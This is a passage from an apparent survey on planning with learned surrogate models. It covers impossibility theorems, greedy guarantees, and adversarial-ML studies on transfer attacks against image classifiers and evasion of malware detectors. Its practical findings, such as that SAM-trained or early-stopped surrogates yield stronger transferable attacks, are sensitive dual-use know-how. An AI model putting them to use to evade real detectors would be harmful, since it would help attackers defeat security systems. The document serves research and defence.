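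- A small or medium-sized sample almost never contains more than a few elements from any one group. The good and bad groups have exactly the same values at that size.
- A large sample almost always contains enough masking elements to cover everything, so its value is the same whichever group is good.
- The planner may therefore be able to work out the groups but has no information about which is the good one. Choosing $k$ masking elements does not help either, because so few of them cover only a small share of the items.

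A surrogate can be accurate on nearly all sets like those in the sample, because the difference between the groups does not show in them. It is inaccurate on sets with many elements from one group, and the best plan is one of those sets.

The resulting theorem is that for every constant $\epsilon>0$, no algorithm can guarantee a fraction $n^{-1/5+\epsilon}$ of the best value from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution the samples come from. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and constant factors, this fraction is 10% for $n=100{,}000$ elements and goes to zero as $n$ grows. If the number of items is also polynomial in $n$, the limit is $2^{-\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant, and this goes to zero more slowly.

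*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the second limit with $\sqrt n$ in place of $\sqrt{\log n}$. This far stronger claim conflicts with another result in the original paper, where Balkanski and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves a fraction of roughly $n^{-1/4}$ for a broader class of functions, given samples from a suitable distribution.

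The obstacle is a lack of information, so unlimited computing power would not remove it, but a planner who can choose queries avoids it. The greedy algorithm starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the element that raises the value most. With access to the true values, it always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value for a coverage function. In the keyword example, one query with four keywords on either topic would supply the missing information.

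The theorem also concerns the worst function in the class, and many scoring functions are easier. In an additive function, such as the linear score in the loan example, each element always contributes the same amount. If each element appears in the samples independently of the others and is neither too rare nor too common, the planner can get arbitrarily close to the best value as $n$ grows. For each element, the planner subtracts the average value of the samples without it from the average value of those with it, then takes the $k$ elements with the largest differences.

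Between these extremes, the result depends on how much the elements overlap. The **curvature** $c$ is the largest fraction of an element's value that can disappear because of the other elements. It is zero for an additive function. On topic B, a keyword reaches three searches alone and adds two when it comes last, so the curvature is 1/3. On topic A, the last keyword adds nothing, so the curvature is 1. The simple method guarantees a fraction of about $(1-c)^2$. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2016), in *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, improve this to

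$$\frac{1-c}{1+c-c^2}$$

which is the best possible. With a curvature of 0.5, the guarantee rises from 25% to 40%.

The same problem can occur with continuous features. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) shows that even approximately minimizing a convex function from samples can require exponentially many samples in the number of features, even if the function is PAC-learnable. With full access to the function, minimizing it would be easy because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

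### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

A surrogate that is accurate everywhere is sufficient for a good plan, but not necessary. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of a function where a set is worth as much as its best element. Most large samples contain at least one valuable element, which hides the values of the poor ones, so the planner may never learn them. The planner can still find the best set, because that set only has to include the best element.

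Qian and colleagues propose a condition between average accuracy and accuracy everywhere. A class of functions is **algorithm-dependent learnable** for a given search algorithm if, with high probability, polynomially many samples give a surrogate that satisfies

$$(1-\beta)f(x)\ \le\ \hat f(x)\ \le\ (1+\beta)f(x)$$

for every $x$ that the algorithm evaluates while it searches the surrogate. The surrogate may be wrong anywhere else.

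One of their theorems applies this to the greedy algorithm and to functions with diminishing returns, where adding an element never lowers the value but adds less as the set grows. Coverage functions are an example. Writing $q=(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, the greedy plan achieves at least this fraction of the best true value:

$$\frac{q/k}{1-q(1-1/k)}\left(1-q^k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^k\right)$$

The proof follows the usual analysis of the greedy algorithm. At each step, the algorithm compares every set it can make by adding one element. The surrogate is accurate on all of these sets, so the one the algorithm picks is nearly as good as the best. Diminishing returns then ensure that nearly best steps lead to a good final set.

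Planning with a greedy algorithm can greatly reduce what the surrogate has to get right. To choose 10 elements out of 1,000, the algorithm evaluates 9,955 sets, while there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets of 10.

The accuracy required on those sets can be strict, though. With $k=10$, the guarantee is 65% for a perfect surrogate and 59% for one with errors of up to 1%. With $k=100$, the same 1% error reduces it from 63% to 31%. The condition limits the error relative to the value of the whole set, but when the planner chooses 100 elements, each may add only about 1% of that value. A 1% error can then be as large as the difference the algorithm measures.

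Projected gradient descent needs the surrogate's gradients to be accurate, rather than its values. If the loss is convex, the allowed region has diameter $D$, and every surrogate gradient along the path is within $\zeta$ of the true one, then the gradient errors add at most about $\zeta D$ to the loss after many steps. The surrogate with the small sine wave in the last section fails this condition, even though its values are accurate to within 0.01.

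These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem because, in the construction with good and bad groups, random samples cannot give a surrogate that meets the condition. The results also depend on the true function having diminishing returns or convexity. Without that structure, a search could end at a mediocre plan and never evaluate anything near the best one, even if the surrogate were accurate for every plan the search evaluated.

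The condition suggests that a planner who can make queries should collect data in rounds. The planner fits a surrogate, runs the search, queries the inputs it evaluated, and refits. Refitting may change the search path, so the planner has to repeat these steps until the surrogate is accurate along it. The queries should include some options that the search rejected, because the greedy guarantee depends on comparing them correctly with the chosen ones. For example, an applicant who tests only saving cannot discover that the surrogate underrates bills.

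A planner with only historical records can't do this, since nobody knows the path before fitting the surrogate. Qian and colleagues instead construct artificial paths from poor designs in the data to better ones, and train a model to continue them. On five standard design problems, their method had the best average rank among 25 methods, at 3.1. They say their theorems motivate the method, but they do not show that its paths satisfy the condition.

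## How plans improve as the training set grows

The worst-case bounds in the last section are of little help in predicting how good a typical plan will be after a given amount of data. Shi and colleagues measured this for the network defender by varying the number of attacks the defender observed, planning on the fitted surrogate each time, and comparing each plan with one made with full knowledge of the attacker.

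### The network defender's solution gap

Each case has a simulated attacker whose scoring function has random weights, and a defender with random losses, costs and budget. The defender observes some attacks, fits $\hat f$ and computes a plan $\hat x$. The gap is

$$\frac{U(\hat x,f)-U(x^*,f)}{U(x^*,f)}$$

where $U(x,f)$ is the expected loss under the attacker's true scoring function and $x^*$ is a reference plan computed on that function. Shi and colleagues averaged each result over 20 cases. They studied two types of attacker, but the two experiments differ in more than the scoring function:

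| | Exponential score | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Features | two thirds on/off, one third continuous | all continuous |
| Room to change a continuous feature | at most 0.25 either way | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Training data | many attacks on each of a few configurations | one attack on each of many configurations |
| How the defender fits the surrogate | by solving for the weights | by gradient descent |
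| Planner | two integer programs | gradient descent, Ipopt, greedy rule |
| Source of the reference plan | integer program | gradient descent |

With the exponential score, the gap was below 0.1 for networks of up to 20 machines. The choice between the two integer programs made no detectable difference in six paired tests (smallest p-value 0.16). Both programs are close to exact, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in the surrogate.

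The defender needed more data to reach a small gap against the neural-network attacker, and Shi and colleagues used up to a million observed attacks. With enough data, planning by gradient descent brought the gap below 0.2 for as many as 50 machines.

Learning errors were small in both experiments, so Shi and colleagues conclude that plans are more sensitive to errors when the scoring function is a neural network. This fits the theory in the last section, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the scoring function. For example, a defender who can set every feature anywhere from 0 to 1 has more inputs to choose from than a more restricted defender, and so will find more of the surrogate's errors. That freedom alone could widen the gap.

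A small learning error is also weak evidence of learning here. The weights of the exponential score lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so with 12 continuous features set at random, two machines typically differ in score by only about a third. A surrogate that ignored the features and gave every machine the same probability would then have a learning error of only about 0.1, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure for the three-layer network. Shi and colleagues mention a learning error just under 0.15 for the network, which would not by itself show that the surrogate had learned anything useful about the attacker.

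Plans also use more extreme feature values than these random test cases. With 12 features, the highest possible exponential score is typically about 20 times the lowest. A surrogate with the correct formula and roughly the right weights will still be roughly accurate at such extremes, but a neural network may not be.

### What the gap leaves out

As in the earlier planning tests, the reference plan for the neural-network attacker comes from gradient descent and may not be optimal. Suppose the reference plan has a loss of 0.40, the defender's plan 0.42, and the optimal plan 0.35. The measured gap is then 5%, but the true gap is 20%. This changes the size of the gaps but not the ranking of the planners, because all planners in a given case are compared with the same reference.

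In that ranking, gradient descent had a significantly smaller gap than the greedy rule at every training size except 1,080 attacks. Ipopt beat the greedy rule only with 100,000 or more training attacks. One likely reason is that errors in the surrogate hide the differences between planners when data are scarce. Gradient descent beat Ipopt at a million attacks with a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence given how many comparisons Shi and colleagues made.

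These gaps are also measured as shares of the lowest loss, not of the available improvement. The machines' losses in these experiments are random numbers between 0 and 1, so a defender who changes nothing can expect a loss of about 0.5. If the best plan reduces this to 0.40, a plan with a gap of 0.1 has a loss of 0.44 and achieves 60% of the possible improvement. If the best plan only reaches 0.45, a plan with the same gap has a loss of 0.495 and achieves 10%.

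The expected shape of the curve depends on the problem. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study a defender who computes a fraud or spam filter from $N$ labelled examples. This defender already knows what each attack is worth, so there is no surrogate to fit, and the only errors come from the sample. Because the average payoff is piecewise linear in the filter's parameters, the probability of missing the exact optimum eventually falls exponentially with $N$, like the chance of picking the wrong feature in the loan example. If the payoff is nearly flat around the optimum, the exponential rate can be very slow, and the useful guarantee is then a worst-case bound on the expected loss, which falls only like $1/\sqrt N$.

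### From solution gaps to success rates

Studies of attacks on classifiers usually report a success rate, the share of manipulated inputs that get the label the attacker wants. A success rate can respond to more data very differently from a solution gap. In the loan example, suppose the lender approves the applicant only if the score rises by a certain amount. Saving adds 0.5 and bills add 0.4, and the chance of picking the right feature grows with the number of observations as before. The chance of approval is then:

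| Observations | Required gain of 0.35 | Required gain of 0.45 | Required gain of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| 400 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% |

The surrogate improves by the same amount in every column, but the applicant benefits only when the threshold lies between what the two features can achieve. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the attack is easy enough to work with a poor surrogate or that it would not work with any surrogate.

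The malware experiment by Biggio and colleagues looks like an easy case. They split 1,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, into 500 for training a detector and 500 for testing it, and repeated this for five random splits. An attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of detector, and trained a surrogate on 100 of the test files, using the detector's labels. Biggio and colleagues trained five such surrogates for each detector and split. They then measured how many malicious files escaped detection when the attacker could add up to 50 keywords and the detector was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake.

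This attacker did almost as well planning on the surrogate as on the detector itself, even though the surrogate's training set was a fifth the size of the detector's. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels worked about as well as training it on the detector's answers, because the detectors labelled almost all the files correctly. Biggio and colleagues treat the number of surrogate samples as a parameter but report results only for 100, so the experiment gives one point on a learning curve. That point is probably on the flat part, at least for linear detectors, because a budget of 50 was far more than the attacker usually needed and left room for adding some of the wrong keywords.

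### When a surrogate costs the attacker most of the success

Limited knowledge mattered far more in an experiment on handwritten digits. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) attacked an image classifier with JSMA, a method that changes the pixels that most influence the output. They ran 100 attacks in each condition. Attacks planned on the target itself succeeded 80% of the time. Attacks planned on a surrogate trained on 70% of the target's training images fooled the surrogate 93% of the time but the target 18% of the time.

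This drop seems to come mainly from planning on a separately trained network instead of on the target. The missing 30% of the images does not explain it, because success rates were still only 18% and 19% in two further conditions where the attacker had 80% of the training set plus other images of the same kind. One of these attackers had 50,000 images in total, as many as the target's owner.

Part of the reason may be that JSMA normally stops as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes, which leaves the image just across the surrogate's decision boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly further away, the attack fails. Biggio and colleagues instead kept lowering the surrogate's score as far as the budget allowed, so their files had a safety margin.

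The choice of training inputs may matter too. Papernot and colleagues had earlier found success rates above 80% for the same attack. Suciu and colleagues attribute these higher rates to the synthetic inputs in that attacker's training set, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target. An attacker with 50,000 ordinary images can therefore do worse than one with fewer but more informative images.

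### Data of the wrong kind

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, built 72 classifiers to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they used two sources of images (Bing and Google), four class balances and three network architectures. Each classifier served as a surrogate against all the classifiers for the same task. They ran 12,960 tests, using seven computed attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring the image.

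The computed attacks did much better when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture. The most successful one, designed to transfer between models, fooled the target almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions on the men-and-women task. An attacker whose surrogate has the wrong architecture can do worse than one who uses no surrogate. Simple edits, which don't need one, beat a computed attack in 79 to 101 of the 336 comparisons for each task, most often when the architectures differed.

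In the least balanced training sets, one class had 3,500 images and the other had 875. When the target model was trained on such a set, disguising an image from the smaller class worked well regardless of the balance of the surrogate's data, but disguising one from the larger class was very difficult.

Logistic regression shows why this can happen. With enough data, changing the proportions of the two classes in the training set shifts the model's constant term but does not change the weights. Going from equal classes to a ratio of 20 to 80 moves the log-odds by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ towards the larger class. Images from the smaller class then need less change to cross the boundary, and images from the larger class need more. A surrogate trained with the wrong balance can therefore rank the possible changes correctly but misjudge how many are necessary. A planner who stops at the surrogate's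 threshold may then stop too early, though one who spends the whole budget to get the highest score is unaffected. Neural networks do not necessarily follow this rule exactly, but the results of Alecci and colleagues show the same pattern.

The less balanced sets were also smaller, with 4,375 images in the least balanced and 7,000 in the balanced one, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of balance and size. But size alone can hardly explain why one class was easy to disguise and the other hard, since both results come from the same classifiers.

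The evidence on image sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared Bing surrogates attacking Google targets with Google surrogates attacking Bing targets, and reported a significant difference for cats and dogs (p = 0.01). This shows that the direction of the mismatch matters, but not how much an attacker loses by using the wrong source, because neither case has a matched surrogate.

### Curves that level off, fluctuate or turn back

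*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) measured attacks at many training set sizes, against detectors that switch between several models or replace them over time. The attacker sent software samples to the detector, recorded its outputs and trained four different surrogates on this data. The attacker then tried a manipulated program on the real detector only if it had fooled at least three of the four surrogates.

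On two collections of Android apps, the evasion rate was already around 40% with two training samples. It rose above 90% against some defences and then levelled off. On a collection of Windows programs, it fluctuated and never exceeded 53%. The attacker could add and remove features in the Android apps but only add them in the Windows programs. This restriction probably explains the lower maximum on Windows at least as much as the quality of the surrogates does.

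Some of the fluctuation arises because one defence replaces its models after a set number of queries. The attacker's later training samples may therefore come from a different detector than the earlier ones, so making more queries enlarges the training set but does not necessarily make it more representative of the detector that will score the final attack.

The way Rashid and Such calculate the evasion rate also makes the curve harder to interpret. They divide the number of programs that evade the detector by the number that first evaded the surrogates. Suppose an attacker starts with 230 malicious programs, of which 200 evade the surrogates and 100 then evade the detector. The evasion rate is 50%. If only 40 programs evade a different set of surrogates and 30 of them evade the detector, the rate rises to 75%, even though far fewer programs evaded the detector.

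Another of their attackers had the detector's own training data. On one Android collection, this was about 7,100 apps, while the attacker who relied on queries had at most 1,423. The extra data helped against the weaker defences but was less useful against those that changed their behaviour more. Rashid and Such suggest this is because surrogates trained on the detector's answers capture its behaviour better, and because a larger training set may lead to more overfitting.

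The first reason is more convincing. For a given model and training procedure, more data usually reduce overfitting. One exception is linear regression without regularization, where the test error can peak when the number of examples is close to the number of features. But the two attackers' labels also differed, since one had the detector's answers and the other had the true labels. More true labels improve a surrogate's accuracy but not necessarily its fidelity.

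Mismatched data can even make plans worse as the sample grows. In the loan example, suppose a hidden fact such as income biases the estimated weight on bills, so that it is 0.55 on average when the true weight is 0.4. The estimated weight on saving is right on average, at 0.5. With the same sampling errors as before, the results are:

| Observations | Chance of the wrong feature | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
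| 25 | 57% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 64% | 12.8% |
| 400 | 76% | 15.2% |
| 1,600 | 92% | 18.4% |

With little data, random errors sometimes outweigh the surrogate's bias and lead the applicant to the right choice. More data reduces these errors, so the applicant chooses wrongly more consistently. The surrogate's predictions for applicants like those in the records keep improving, and it is not overfitting.

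An apparent reversal can also be due to chance. Suciu and colleagues suggest that success may not always rise with the attacker's knowledge, based on a separate attack that plants misleading images in the target's training data. When the attacker had 70% of the original training set, 76% of the attacks would have worked, compared with 74% with the full set. Each figure comes from 100 attacks, so a two-point difference is well within sampling error.

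### What a sound learning curve holds fixed

To isolate the effect of more data, a researcher has to use the same planner, number of starting points and time limit at every training set size. Running the same planner on the true scoring function as well separates planning error from learning error.

The budget and the list of allowed changes also have to stay the same. Repeating the whole curve at several budgets helps, since at a single budget every surrogate may succeed or every surrogate may fail. Plotting the result of making no changes alongside the curve shows how much there was to gain at each budget.

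If the batch size and the number of epochs stay the same, a surrogate with ten times the data also gets ten times as many training steps, so the curve mixes the effect of more data with the effect of more training. Shi and colleagues changed several training settings for the neural-network attacker once the data set exceeded 10,000 attacks, and part of the improvement on larger sets may come from that change. Using the same number of steps at every size removes the difference in steps but may leave surrogates undertrained on the larger sets. The alternative is to tune the training separately at each size, with the same procedure and the same amount of tuning.

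The smaller training sets should be random subsets of the largest one, with the same sources, class proportions and type of label. Otherwise the kind of data changes along with the amount. If the target changes over time, the researcher should freeze it while collecting the data and testing the plans, or treat the changes as a separate variable.

Finally, each point needs enough repetitions, with new random samples and new starting weights for the surrogate. Twenty runs may be too few. In the original loan example, the expected gap falls from 7.2% with 25 observations to 4.8% with 100, but each run gives a gap of either 0% or 20%, so averages over 20 runs vary a lot. If the runs at the two sizes are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that the measured gap stays the same or rises. Cutting that chance to 2.5% takes more than 100 runs at each size. Fewer runs are enough if every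 size uses the same simulated targets and each larger sample adds to the smaller one, because some of the random variation then affects both points equally.

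## Learning rate, epochs and the training objective

Two planners with the same data and the same search can produce different plans if they trained their surrogates differently. The learning rate and the number of steps determine how closely a surrogate fits its data, and the training objective determines which errors count most. In the study of the network defender, these settings changed partway through the range of data sizes.

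### The settings behind the data-size curve

Shi and colleagues tried several values for each setting of the neural-network surrogate. The table gives the values they kept, with the rejected ones in brackets:

| Setting | Up to 10,000 attacks | More than 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 (0.001, 0.01) | 0.1 (0.001, 0.01) |
| Epochs | 20 (10, 40) | 30 (20, 60) |
| Steps per epoch | 10 (20) | 30 (20, 40) |
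| Batch size | number of attacks ÷ number of epochs | 5,000 (120, 600) |

An epoch here is a fixed number of steps, not a pass through the data, so training takes 20 × 10 = 200 steps on the smaller sets and 30 × 30 = 900 on the larger ones. Going from 10,000 attacks to 100,000 also raises the batch size from 500 to 5,000, which makes each step less noisy. Longer training and larger batches may explain part of the improvement on the larger sets.

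The settings are the same at 100,000 attacks and at a million, so that part of the curve better shows the effect of more data. But 900 steps cover the smaller set about 45 times and the larger one only 4.5 times, so the surrogate may not have learned all it could from the million attacks.

Shi and colleagues report results only for the learning rates and epoch counts they kept, so their study doesn't show how the solution gap depends on either. They also don't state in the table whether they chose these values by learning error or by the quality of the plans.

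The chosen learning rate was the highest one tried, so an even higher one might have done better. The short training may explain the choice. RMSProp divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so one step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, 200 steps in the same direction would move a parameter by only 0.2 or 0.3, while the networks' initial parameters were random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. A rate of 0.1 covers that distance in a few steps, but the parameters may then keep jumping by about 0.1 near the best fit. More data would not remove the resulting error, but lowering the rate towards the end of training could.

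### Stopping for prediction and stopping for the plan

With too few steps, a surrogate still depends heavily on its starting values. In the loan example, suppose the applicant has a large set of exact scores, and that saving and bills vary equally among past applicants, with a correlation of 0.9. Training starts from weights of 0.1 for saving and 0.3 for bills, and reduces the squared error with a learning rate of 0.25:

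| Steps | Weight on saving | Weight on bills | Variation in scores left unexplained | Feature chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 31% | bills |
| 2 | 0.364 | 0.535 | 0.5% | bills |
| 22 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.06% | saving |
| 50 | 0.488 | 0.412 | 0.003% | saving |

After two steps the surrogate predicts almost perfectly, but it takes another twenty to put the weights in the right order. The two features usually rise and fall together, so predictions depend mostly on the sum of the weights. Training corrects the sum almost at once, but corrects the difference by only 5% per step. If the scores contained random scatter, the improvement after the second step would be hard to see on validation data, the cases set aside to check the surrogate during training. An applicant who stopped when the validation error levelled off could easily stop before the weights were in the right order.

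Scatter in the records is also a reason not to train for too long. It most distorts the estimated difference between the two weights, because the data contain little information about it, and further training fits the surrogate more closely to this distortion. Stopping early can therefore improve predictions, but it does not necessarily improve the plan. If both weights start at zero, training moves their difference steadily from zero towards the value that best fits the sample. The same weight is then larger from the first step onward, so the applicant makes the same choice no matter when training stops.

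The best point to stop training the surrogate can thus be later for planning than for prediction, or the stopping point may not matter at all. In experiments on image classifiers, the best point for planning was usually earlier.

### Undertrained surrogates and the cut in the learning rate

In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained five types of network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and saved copies during training. They considered a surrogate fully trained at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which came between epochs 80 and 89. They computed manipulations on copies saved before that epoch and tested them on separately trained targets.

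One attack cut the accuracy of a GoogLeNet target to 26.6% when planned on a fully trained ResNet18 surrogate, and to 5.6% when planned on the best checkpoint saved during its training. Against another ResNet18, the figures were 15.6% and 2.2%. The checkpoints that produced stronger attacks were less accurate at classifying ordinary images.

The gains were mostly smaller on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. Attacks planned on the same surrogate cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 24.1% when the surrogate was fully trained and to 18.3% at the best intermediate epoch. MobileNetV2 surrogates gained nothing from stopping early. Picking the best epoch after seeing the results makes early stopping look slightly better than it is. However, for all except one of the attack methods, the best epoch was the same for every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on their own models.

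Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, linked the best epoch for transfer to the learning rate. They trained a surrogate on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, the manipulations transferred best from a copy saved between epochs 51 and 55. They then trained new surrogates with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer always peaked soon after the cut, though the peak was smaller with the cut at epoch 25 because the surrogate was still far from fitting its data. With a constant rate, transfer levelled off without a peak. An attacker therefore can't pick a good stopping point from the number of epochs alone.

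Gubri and colleagues trained some surrogates on data altered to contain mostly robust features, which small changes to an image do not disturb, and others on data altered to contain mostly fragile ones. Transfer peaked and then declined in both cases. This conflicts with an earlier explanation for the decline, that networks learn robust features first and later learn fragile ones, which differ more between models. If that were so, a surrogate trained only on fragile features should keep improving as an attack tool.

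One proposed explanation is based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. Sharpness fell abruptly when the learning rate was cut, just as transfer peaked, and then rose slowly as transfer declined. According to this explanation, a high learning rate makes training bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. A lower rate lets it descend, but with further training it settles into a narrow hole specific to that network.

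This timing could be a coincidence, so they also trained surrogates with methods that reduce sharpness directly. One of these, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), first moves the weights $w$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L\left(w_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}\right)$$

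where $\eta$ is the learning rate. SAM beat early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points. With an unusually large $\rho$, transfer was highest at the end of training, so short training does not seem to be useful in itself. It helps ordinary training because it stops before sharpness rises again.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Sharpness concerns changes to a network's weights, but an attacker changes the input. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains transfer by two properties of the loss as a function of the input.

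**Gradient similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a linear score with a limit on the sum of squared changes, it gives the solution gap exactly. The plan moves the features in the direction of the estimated weights $\hat w$, so its true gain is the best possible gain times the cosine $S$ between $\hat w$ and the true weights $w$:

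$$\text{solution gap} = 1 - S, \qquad S = \frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\|w\|\,\|\hat w\|}$$

For the applicant who has the weights 0.5 and 0.4 swapped, $S$ is 0.976, which gives the 2.4% gap found earlier.

**Smoothness** is how little the gradient changes as the input changes. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the largest curvature of the loss, so lower curvature means a smoother model. On a surrogate with high curvature, a search can follow small bumps that the target does not have. For example, the nearly exact surrogate $0.5x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ from the section on planning has a curvature of up to 100, while the true score has zero curvature.

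Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer that increases with both properties. As a function of gradient similarity it has roughly the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1-S}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive. It uses the lowest similarity over all inputs, so it is too pessimistic to predict actual success rates, and the researchers use it mainly to decide what to measure.

Zhang and colleagues' main puzzle concerned adversarial training, which trains a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them. Surrogates trained on slightly manipulated images gave better attacks than ordinary surrogates, but those trained on heavily manipulated images gave worse ones. The measurements suggest that this happened because smoothness improved quickly with small manipulations and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept falling as the manipulations grew. They attribute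 the fall to training on images unlike those the target had learned from.

The following success rates are for manipulations computed on CIFAR-10 surrogates and tried on a ResNet50 target, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 on a scale of 255:

| How the surrogate was trained | Transfer success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images), strongest setting | 31.3% |
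| Penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to the input | 94.1% |
| SAM | 97.5% |
| SAM with the same penalty | 98.6% |

Mixup and similar changes to the training images are popular because they make classifiers more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues found that the changes that improved accuracy most were the worst for transfer. An attacker who chose the surrogate with the best test accuracy could therefore end up with one of the worst for planning attacks.

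SAM produced less smooth surrogates than the penalty did but had better gradient similarity, and combining SAM with the penalty worked best. SAM's success in the experiments of Gubri and colleagues may therefore be due partly to better gradient similarity and only partly to sharpness.

### When the target's learning rate changes

The target's owner also chooses a learning rate. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied it while keeping the attacker's surrogates at their default settings. They tested a transfer attack planned on ten surrogates and a query attack that searched the target directly with up to 500 queries per image. For a single network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

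| Target's learning rate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

A lower learning rate made the target much harder to attack through a surrogate, but easier to attack with queries and less accurate on ordinary images.

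Zimmer and Karame report improvements of up to 64% against transfer attacks and up to 28% against query attacks. Both figures are differences in percentage points for a group of three networks trained on separate parts of the data. Under transfer attack, this group's accuracy was 2% at a learning rate of 0.2, 7% at the default rate of 0.1, and 66% at 0.001. Lowering the rate from the default to 0.001 therefore gained 59 points, but ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Under query attack, accuracy rose from 20% at a rate of 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1, so a defender who uses the default rate already has the full 28-point improvement.

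The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under transfer attack from 11% to 21%, but cut accuracy on unattacked images from 69% to 56%.

Zimmer and Karame explain the results by the smoothness of the target model. Earlier research found that a lower learning rate tends to produce sharper solutions in weight space. Zimmer and Karame assume that sharper solutions are also less smooth in input space. Gradients on a less smooth target should agree less with those on a typical surrogate, so fewer manipulations should transfer.

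The second step is uncertain. Zimmer and Karame found higher input curvature at lower learning rates on a sample of 100 images. But Zhang and colleagues, who used training penalties instead of the learning rate, describe the effect of weight-space sharpness on input smoothness as "marginal and unstable".

The mathematical argument for the last step has a gap. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper bound on the probability of transfer, which is the sum of a term for the surrogate and a term for the target. The target's term is

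$$\frac{\xi}{\ell - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss on ordinary inputs, $\ell$ is its lowest loss for any wrong label, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the manipulation, $B$ is the largest possible gradient, $S$ is the highest gradient similarity and $\sigma$ is the largest curvature. The bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be small enough for the denominator to be positive.

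They state that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth, but this holds only if $S$ drops enough to outweigh the effect of $\sigma$. A less smooth target has a larger $\sigma$, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. In their measurements, the median similarity drops from about 0.25 to about 0 as the learning rate falls. If $S$ dropped by the same amount, the factor in brackets would go from 1.79 to 1.71, and a 5% increase in $B$ would cancel the change. The experiments show that a lower learning rate can reduce transfer, and lower gradient similarity is a plausible reason, but the bound does not prove it.

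A transfer attack can have a high success rate even when the similarity is low. In the linear case above, a similarity of 0.25 would mean a solution gap of 75%, yet the transfer attack succeeded almost every time against the single network at the default learning rate.

For query attacks, Zimmer and Karame use an existing bound on the smallest manipulation $\delta$ that works. If the loss has to rise by $c$ and its gradient is $g$, then

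$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

If the loss surface has no curvature, the attacker must move at least $c/\|g\|$. Curvature can make the loss rise faster, so a smaller change may be enough. These distances are only lower bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't show that smaller manipulations exist, or that an attacker with 500 queries would find them.

The transfer results hold for an attacker who keeps the default settings. If low gradient similarity protects the target, an attacker who trains surrogates at the target's learning rate might recover some of the lost success.

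### Training the surrogate for the quality of the plan

All these experiments train the surrogate to match outcomes, which improves the plan only indirectly, if at all. **Decision-focused learning** instead trains the surrogate so that the plan made from it does well. The usual approach, fitting the surrogate first and planning afterwards, is called two-stage learning.

*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why the two can differ. A defender has one guard to divide among three targets, and a successful attack does the same damage at each. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and picks the one with the highest value times the probability that it is unguarded. The best plan is to guard each of the first two half the time. An attack then succeeds half the time, if the attacker breaks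 ties in the defender's favour.

A defender who estimates the three targets' values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 finds this plan, although the last estimate is completely wrong. Estimates of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24 are five times closer to the truth but lead the defender to guard the third target 12% of the time. The attacker then attacks one of the first two and succeeds 56% of the time.

To train for the quality of the plan, the defender needs to know how a small change in the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ would affect the true result. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

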